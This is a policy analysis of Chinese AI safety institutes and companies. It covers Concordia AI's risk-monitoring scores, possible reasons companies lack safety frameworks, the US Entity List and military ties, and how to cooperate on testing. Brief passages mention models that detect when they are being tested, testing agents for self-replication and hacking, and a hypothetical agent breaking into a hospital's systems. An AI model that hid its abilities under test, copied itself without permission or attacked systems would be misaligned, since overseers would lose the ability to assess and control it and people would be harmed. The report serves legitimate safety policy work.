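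Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform could influence companies without access to their unreleased models, since a bad public score might embarrass a company into improving. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the latest version, 2.0, scores 47 models on capability and safety and adds manipulation to the original four kinds of risk. The platform is free to read in Chinese and English, so the companies almost certainly know about it.

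A company's response to a warning may not show in the overall risk index. Suppose, for simplicity, that the index multiplies a model's capability score by the share of dangerous requests it answers. A model that scores 40 and answers half of these requests has a risk of 20. If its successor scores 80 and answers 40 per cent, the risk rises by 60 per cent to 32, even though the company improved its safeguards. To judge whether a warning worked, an outsider has to look at the safety scores separately.

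The early falls in risk for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models are encouraging, but they happened before Concordia published *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, so the companies can't have been reacting to it. They may have been responding to earlier criticism, to customers or to new regulations, or their training methods may have improved.

By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control was not, although Concordia had been publishing warnings about both. This suggests that its warnings were not the main cause of the improvement. Misuse also creates immediate problems for a company, such as complaints, bad publicity and trouble with officials, and these are probably stronger reasons to act than a monitor's score.

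The severalfold rise in the indices that Concordia reported in August does not reliably show how the companies responded either, because part of the rise may come from the new version of the monitor. Running last year's models through version 2.0 would show how much.

Labenz, summarizing the latest scores, puts OpenAI and Anthropic well ahead of everyone else on safety. He thinks much of the reported gap between American and Chinese companies would disappear without those two. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI has found a similar order in tests of how easily people can get past models' safeguards, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still. Anthropic sponsored the podcast episode, but the ranking doesn't depend on Labenz's opinion alone, since Gleave's tests support it from outside Concordia.

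Concordia has a potential conflict of interest, because it scores Zhipu's models and also wrote a framework with Zhipu. Working with a company may make Concordia's warnings more persuasive, but readers should be able to see that it treats Zhipu's models like any other. Concordia could test its influence by sending each developer a list of weaknesses before publication, then checking whether the next model improves more on those than on weaknesses it had not reported.

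### Do companies see safety standards as the state's job?

Labenz guesses that the Seoul frameworks are missing because Chinese companies see it as the government's job to set safety standards and their own job to meet them. On this view, a company that published its own framework might seem disrespectful or overstepping. He formed this opinion on a two-week trip, from conversations with people he agreed not to name, so others can't easily check it.

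Labenz's account of how regulation works makes it plausible that companies would wait for instructions before doing anything about a new risk. Companies speak to the CAC every week and sometimes every day. A new service goes through a provincial review and then a national one. In 2023 the government held up the launch of Chinese chatbots for about six months while officials wrote the rules. Labenz also found that companies expect the standards to become stricter and seem willing to meet them.

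But the companies do sometimes challenge official standards. When a draft rule required AI systems to give accurate answers, companies told the government that they couldn't guarantee this, and officials relaxed the requirement. Companies have also made public safety promises. Zhipu signed safety commitments at Seoul, co-wrote a risk framework and put a security review into its licence, apparently without getting into trouble. This suggests that publishing a framework isn't a breach of etiquette.

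The conjecture is also about the government rather than the institutes, which can't approve or ban a model. A company could believe that the state should set safety standards and still see no reason to follow Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework until a regulator adopted it.

A shortage of computing power is one alternative explanation. Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese companies with less computing power for safety testing. They have an interest in saying so, since they want the limits lifted, but it may still be true. A shortage would fit Labenz's impression that the smaller start-ups do the least. It fits 2026 less well, since the most visible steps on cyber risk came from Zhipu and Moonshot, which are far smaller than Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. Writing a policy on when to stop a release also takes very little computing power.

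Competition probably matters more. Downloadable models win users quickly, and a company that waits months for an institute's assessment could lose users to a rival. The 11-day and 14-day gaps for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 leave little time for thorough outside testing. Labenz conjectures that Chinese companies also take comfort from being behind. If an American company has sold a model of similar ability for months without a disaster, they assume that their own is fairly safe. One large Chinese technology company also runs an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and reports on them every day.

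One weakness in this reasoning is that the American companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and can block dangerous users. Their experience doesn't show what happens when anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

The regulators' priorities are the best-supported explanation. Graylin found that Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and the rules mostly concern information and content. CAICT ranked loss of control among its medium-to-low priorities in a report described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Because regulation applies mainly to services, a company can also publish a model's weights without anyone having to assess what its most dangerous users could do with it. Officials seem confident that they could remove a dangerous model from Chinese servers later.

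Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* concludes from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asks whether Beijing has any mechanism to catch a dangerous model before its developer publishes it. If it has none, officials may have allowed these releases because nobody had to present the models to them, not because they had judged the risk.

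Labenz's conjecture and the regulatory explanation both predict that companies will do little more than the state requires. They differ on what companies will do when a state institute has published a detailed guideline but the state hasn't set a rule. Companies that wanted the state to lead, as Labenz conjectures, would probably welcome the guideline as the closest thing to an official standard, while companies that act only when a regulator requires it would ignore the guideline. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework has been public since July 2025, and apart from Zhipu's work on the companion, there is little sign that any of the six companies has adopted it. That favours the regulatory explanation, although competition and cost may also help to explain why companies don't go further.

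The regulators' priorities may be changing. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models for security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

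ByteDance's new department and Zhipu's two-week evaluation both became public within about six weeks of the ministry's meeting, but the meeting was about foreign access, so the timing is only weak evidence of a connection. If a security review becomes compulsory and regulators assign the testing to Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT, companies will have to hand over models before release regardless of what they think of the institutes. Deference would then be easiest to see in cases the rules don't cover, for example if a company asked the laboratory to test an exempt model and delayed the release when the results were bad.

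## Do national-security ties undermine the institutes as international safety partners?

National-security ties make some of the institutes poor partners for work on cyberattacks or unreleased models, but they are a much weaker objection to joint statements and shared definitions. The ties vary by institute. The US government restricts exports to both Peng Cheng Laboratory and BAAI. Peng Cheng has well-documented military partners, but the US government published no evidence when it accused BAAI of defence work. A study critical of Western research ties with China links Zhejiang Lab to several military institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory's known security ties are with the police and the surveillance industry, not the armed forces.

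An official listing shows that a government considers an institute a risk, though it may not explain why. A contract or joint programme is usually better evidence because it shows what an institute does with the military. Shared staff or board members give an institute and the military a channel for exchanging ideas, but don't show that they use it. General exposure to Chinese law is the weakest evidence about any particular institute, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation in the country to assist state intelligence work.

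### BAAI and the US Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to its Entity List on 25 March 2025. Exporters need a licence from the department to supply listed foreign organisations with American goods, software or technology. The bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says that BAAI and the company Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". It also says that the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence.

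BAAI builds large models, but the notice doesn't specify whether it worked on the chips. The notice also doesn't identify a model, a contract or a military customer. It lists BAAI and the company on the same floor of a Beijing building, which suggests a connection between them but not that either did defence work.

The standard of proof is fairly low. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that the organisation acts against US security or foreign-policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so BAAI could stay on the list even if most of the committee came to doubt the evidence.

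The bureau may have listed BAAI as much for its importance to Chinese AI as for any dealings with the military. It added 80 organisations from several countries that day and titled its press release *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

BAAI said it was "shocked" that the department had listed a "private non-profit scientific research institution", and called the decision baseless (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also said that its research is public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, in the state-run China Daily). BAAI called itself "non-governmental", according to the South China Morning Post. That may describe its legal form, but government bodies founded it.

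BAAI's openness does not refute the accusation, since an institute can publish most of its work and still do some for the military. But because anyone can download BAAI's open models, finding one in military use would not show that BAAI had built it for that purpose. A military contract or a model designed to military specifications would be much stronger evidence.

### What the listing forbids and what it leaves open

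Exporters need a licence to send BAAI any goods, software or technical information covered by US export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. A provision in BAAI's entry extends the rules to some products that foreign companies make with American technology. A British institute that wanted to send BAAI a server with advanced chips might therefore need a US licence.

The rules apply to what BAAI receives, so foreigners can still read its papers and download its models. US export law generally exempts published information, so scientists can discuss a public benchmark with BAAI or speak at its conference. The American scientist Andrew Barto gave a keynote there in June 2026, more than a year after the listing. Sharing unpublished test code or giving private technical advice would be riskier, and a careful university would consult a lawyer first.

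The listing also did not cut off all access to American models. BAAI's FlagEval team and its partners at Peking University tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released several months after the listing.

The Wire China (2025) argued that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. This seems likely even where cooperation remains legal, because a cautious foreign institute could choose a Chinese partner that isn't on the list. Taiwan has also put BAAI on its export-control list, according to the database OpenSanctions.

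### Peng Cheng Laboratory's military partners

The United States listed Peng Cheng Laboratory eleven weeks before it listed BAAI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) groups the laboratory with six other Chinese organisations, several of them specialists in optics. It accuses all seven, as a group, of acquiring American items for military modernisation and of ties to work such as developing hypersonic weapons and modelling the damage weapons cause. Modelling hypersonic flight takes a lot of computing power, so Peng Cheng could plausibly have contributed its supercomputers, but the notice does not specify what each organisation did.

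The restrictions on BAAI were broader than those first placed on Peng Cheng, whose original entry lacks the extra provision on foreign-made products. But the public evidence of military links is much stronger for Peng Cheng, so the severity of a listing is a poor guide to how much outsiders know about an institute.

Most of that evidence comes from *Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a CSET study of five Chinese cyber ranges with ties to the military or security services. Peng Cheng Laboratory had research partnerships with 21 universities, 13 research organisations and 25 businesses. The partners included a national-defence laboratory, several state-owned arms manufacturers and the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

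Shanghai Jiao Tong University, another partner, signed an agreement in 2017 with the PLA's cyber and space branch to develop "new combat forces". Cary links the university to state-sponsored hacking. One of its professors, Li Jianhua, is involved in Peng Cheng Laboratory and runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory that studies AI for cyberattack and defence.

Cary infers from these links that the PLA "may" use Peng Cheng's range to practise attacks, though a summary table in the same study suggests that state hacking teams are likely to use it. He also suggests that hackers could use AI to plan attacks on a simulated network before trying the real one, but he does not claim that the laboratory has done this. MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* reports that the military is believed to use the range. It adds that Fang Binxing, who helped create both the range and China's internet-censorship system,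 has called for using AI to make cyberattacks more effective and harder to detect.

Peng Cheng Laboratory's partnerships with military institutions are well documented, but military use of its cyber range is an inference. The partnerships alone make the laboratory a poor choice for joint tests of AI systems' hacking abilities.

Peng Cheng's national-security ties are a weaker reason to avoid everyone connected with it than to avoid the lab itself. Its partners also include Peking and Tsinghua Universities, whose scientists are central to Chinese AI safety. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is a partner in BAAI's FlagSafe platform and had two groups on Concordia AI's 2024 list of leading safety teams. Kharon, a company that investigates sanctions risks, reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong is now on a US defence department list because of its military ties. A foreign institute that refused to deal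 with any partner of a listed organisation could talk to few Chinese safety researchers.

### Zhejiang Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Zhejiang Lab's military connections resemble Peng Cheng's, though the evidence is thinner. Cary found that a committee overseeing Zhejiang Lab's key technologies included representatives of the National University of Defense Technology and a state-owned military electronics group. The lab was also studying how to attack and defend industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. It had agreed to work with a university on using AI to find software flaws. Both kinds of research can help defenders as well as attackers.

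The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) goes further and reports partnerships with six PLA institutes. The press release summarises the same critical study that estimated the lab's funding, but it doesn't describe the work or give the institutes' names, which would let others check the claim.

The Pentagon added Alibaba, which helped found Zhejiang Lab, to its list of Chinese military companies, but this is weaker evidence. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* reports that a company can qualify through indirect ties to the PLA, and Alibaba's ties need not involve the lab.

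None of these sources connects Shanghai AI Laboratory with the military, but none was written to examine the lab, so this is only mildly reassuring. The lab does have ties to domestic security. It has shared staff with SenseTime, which the United States has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang, and a technical standard lists it alongside a police research institute.

| Institute | Official listing | Partnerships and joint work | Shared people |
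|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | US Entity List; Taiwan's export-control list | US notice alleges defence work without naming a programme | No military example in the US notice |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | US Entity List | Partnerships with military and arms-industry bodies | A professor who runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory |
| Zhejiang Lab | Not in the notices naming BAAI or Peng Cheng | Six PLA partners, according to one study | Military university represented on a committee |
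| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not in the notices naming BAAI or Peng Cheng | A standard with a police research institute | Staff in common with SenseTime |

### Does state control rule out cooperation?

The arguments against cooperating with the institutes support caution about some activities more than a refusal to cooperate at all. Opponents can argue that the Chinese state controls the institutes, that safety tests can help attackers, and that joint statements mainly serve Chinese diplomacy. Each of these claims is at least partly true.

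None of the four institutes could easily refuse an order from the security services, so foreign partners should assume that the Chinese government can obtain anything they share. That is a good reason not to share secrets, but a much weaker reason not to discuss a published paper, which the government can read anyway.

State ties can also make an institute more useful. A scientist with no access to officials could agree that a model was dangerous but be unable to do anything about it. Zhou Bowen can at least take a warning to the regulators he meets through TC260.

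Foreign AI safety institutes serve their own states' security too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department, which also manages the Entity List. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills, they also informed their governments about a rival's technology. A Chinese institute could reasonably worry about how those governments would use anything it shared.

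American and British organisations, however, can challenge their governments in independent courts, and journalists there can investigate security programmes with less fear of punishment than in China. A Chinese institute therefore has fewer ways to resist an improper government request, and outsiders are less likely to hear about one. This justifies stricter limits on what a foreign partner sends to China, but it isn't a reason to reject a Chinese test result that others can check by repeating the test.

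### Could safety tests help attackers?

The results of testing how well AI models can hack can help developers add safeguards, but they can also show an attacker which model to use and how to get past the points where that model fails. This is a particular concern with Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has a cyber range to practise on and military partners who might want the results.

However, much of the basic testing method is already public. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing tool, without a formal partnership. The most sensitive material is usually unpublished, such as a set of questions about making a pathogen or an unusually effective way to bring out a model's hacking ability. Partners can agree on how to run and score a test while keeping this material private.

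Refusing to share tests also has drawbacks. Anyone can download China's leading open models, so people in other countries benefit if Chinese testers find dangerous abilities before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) estimates that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones. Sharing a good test could therefore help Chinese developers prepare for a risk that American companies had encountered several months earlier.

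The clearest examples of harm from research cooperation come from surveillance research rather than safety testing. The Human Rights Foundation reports that a $13 million British programme listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner in research on recognising people by how they walk, and that the US Navy's research office helped fund work with the lab on tracking several people in a crowd. Ordinary scientific contact is also extensive. MERICS counted 556 AI papers by Peng Cheng researchers and Europe-based colleagues between 2017 and 2022. A government that wants to limit security risks might achieve more by reviewing projects like these than by stopping scientists from comparing safety benchmarks.

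### Do diplomatic motives make statements worthless?

Joint statements bring China diplomatic benefits. CnAISDA debuted at an international summit before it had any visible staff, and BAAI cited its part in safety dialogues when it objected to the US listing. A foreign scientist who signs a statement with an institute may therefore improve the institute's reputation, even if the statement doesn't change how the institute works.

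But a statement can be useful whatever its signatories' motives. If both sides agree that a model should not copy itself to other computers without permission, critics can judge Chinese and American models by that limit. A government praised for a commitment also has some reason to avoid an obvious breach.

The risk is that a foreign government gives too much in return for an institute's signature. It shouldn't treat the signature as evidence that the institute does no military work or as a reason to loosen export controls. It could reasonably ask for something more demanding, such as published tests of the institute's own models.

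### Sorting activities by risk

The strength of the case for cooperation depends on what a partner would learn or receive:

| Activity | What the partner could gain | Security risk | Plausible Chinese partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statements | Prestige and public support | Low | All four institutes |
| Shared definitions | Common terms for dangers and warning signs | Low | All four institutes |
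| Exchange of test methods | Anything from public code to better ways of eliciting dangerous abilities | Low to high | Shanghai AI Laboratory; BAAI for published methods |
| Access to unreleased models | A powerful tool, perhaps without safeguards | High | None on present evidence |

Test methods need the most care because their risks vary widely. One fairly safe exercise would use a model whose weights are already public. The British and American institutes have tested Kimi K3, so Shanghai AI Laboratory could test the same weights, and each side could publish its scores. Neither side would have to share a secret model or hidden test questions.

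If the scores agreed, each side would have more reason to trust the other's method. If one side found a serious hacking ability that the other had missed, the partners would want to know why, and the explanation might include a technique that would also help an attacker. They could agree beforehand to compare only the type of task and the success rate, not the instructions that worked.

Each side could test its own models while they are still secret and share a short warning if it found a dangerous ability. The other side could not check the warning and would have to trust it, but neither would be giving a rival a powerful new tool.

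### Who takes part in the Singapore Consensus

Multilateral cooperation has continued mainly on low-risk work. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. It grew out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, following the first in 2025.

Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory sat on the 14-member steering committee, and four of his colleagues, including safety-team leader Shao Jing, were contributors. Two people from CAICT also took part, along with researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Other participants came from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the European Union's AI Office, but none came from BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab or a US government institute.

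BAAI's absence doesn't show that the Entity List kept it out. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and a Huawei employee still contributed. BAAI may have declined, or the organisers may have preferred to invite somebody else.

Casper and Mindermann note that the contributors gave their personal views, so the five people from Shanghai did not commit their laboratory to anything. Concordia AI, the laboratory's partner on its risk framework, supplied a steering-committee member, a lead writer and some of the secretariat. That relationship might partly explain why the laboratory had so many contributors, though its technical record alone would justify including it.

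The priorities are more specific than those in many joint statements. They include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, experiments that retrain an open model to do harm, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. The contributors believe that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting research often benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost".

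That argument is convincing for research on whether a model hides its abilities, but less so for harder tests of AI's offensive cyber skills, another of their priorities. The consensus makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Cyber tests need a similar exception for security, or at least an agreement about which results to withhold.

### The China–US dialogue

Official talks between China and the United States could go beyond shared priorities, but the institutes have no confirmed role in them. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to start an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold the next round of talks in November, Mint's *US-China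 AI hotline* reported.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both do this kind of work, so either could advise the Chinese side even if only officials attended.

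The first reported result concerned military AI instead. Ten days after his speech, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips the same week. The two governments can evidently cooperate on one danger while competing hard elsewhere, although the article mentions no exchange of test methods.

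The incident channel may need technical staff more than the leaders' talks do. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said each country would first have to require its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggested the technical staff could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country.

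If an agent running on a Chinese model shut down an American hospital's computers, American officials would want to know whether it was an accident or an attack, and how to stop any other copies. Chinese officials would need people who could examine the model quickly, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has experience testing agents for hacking and self-replication. But explaining how the agent got in might reveal a weakness that somebody else could exploit. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

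As of 17 November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an easier choice than BAAI or Peng Cheng Laboratory. If China chose either of the latter, American officials might need a US export licence to send it unpublished test software.
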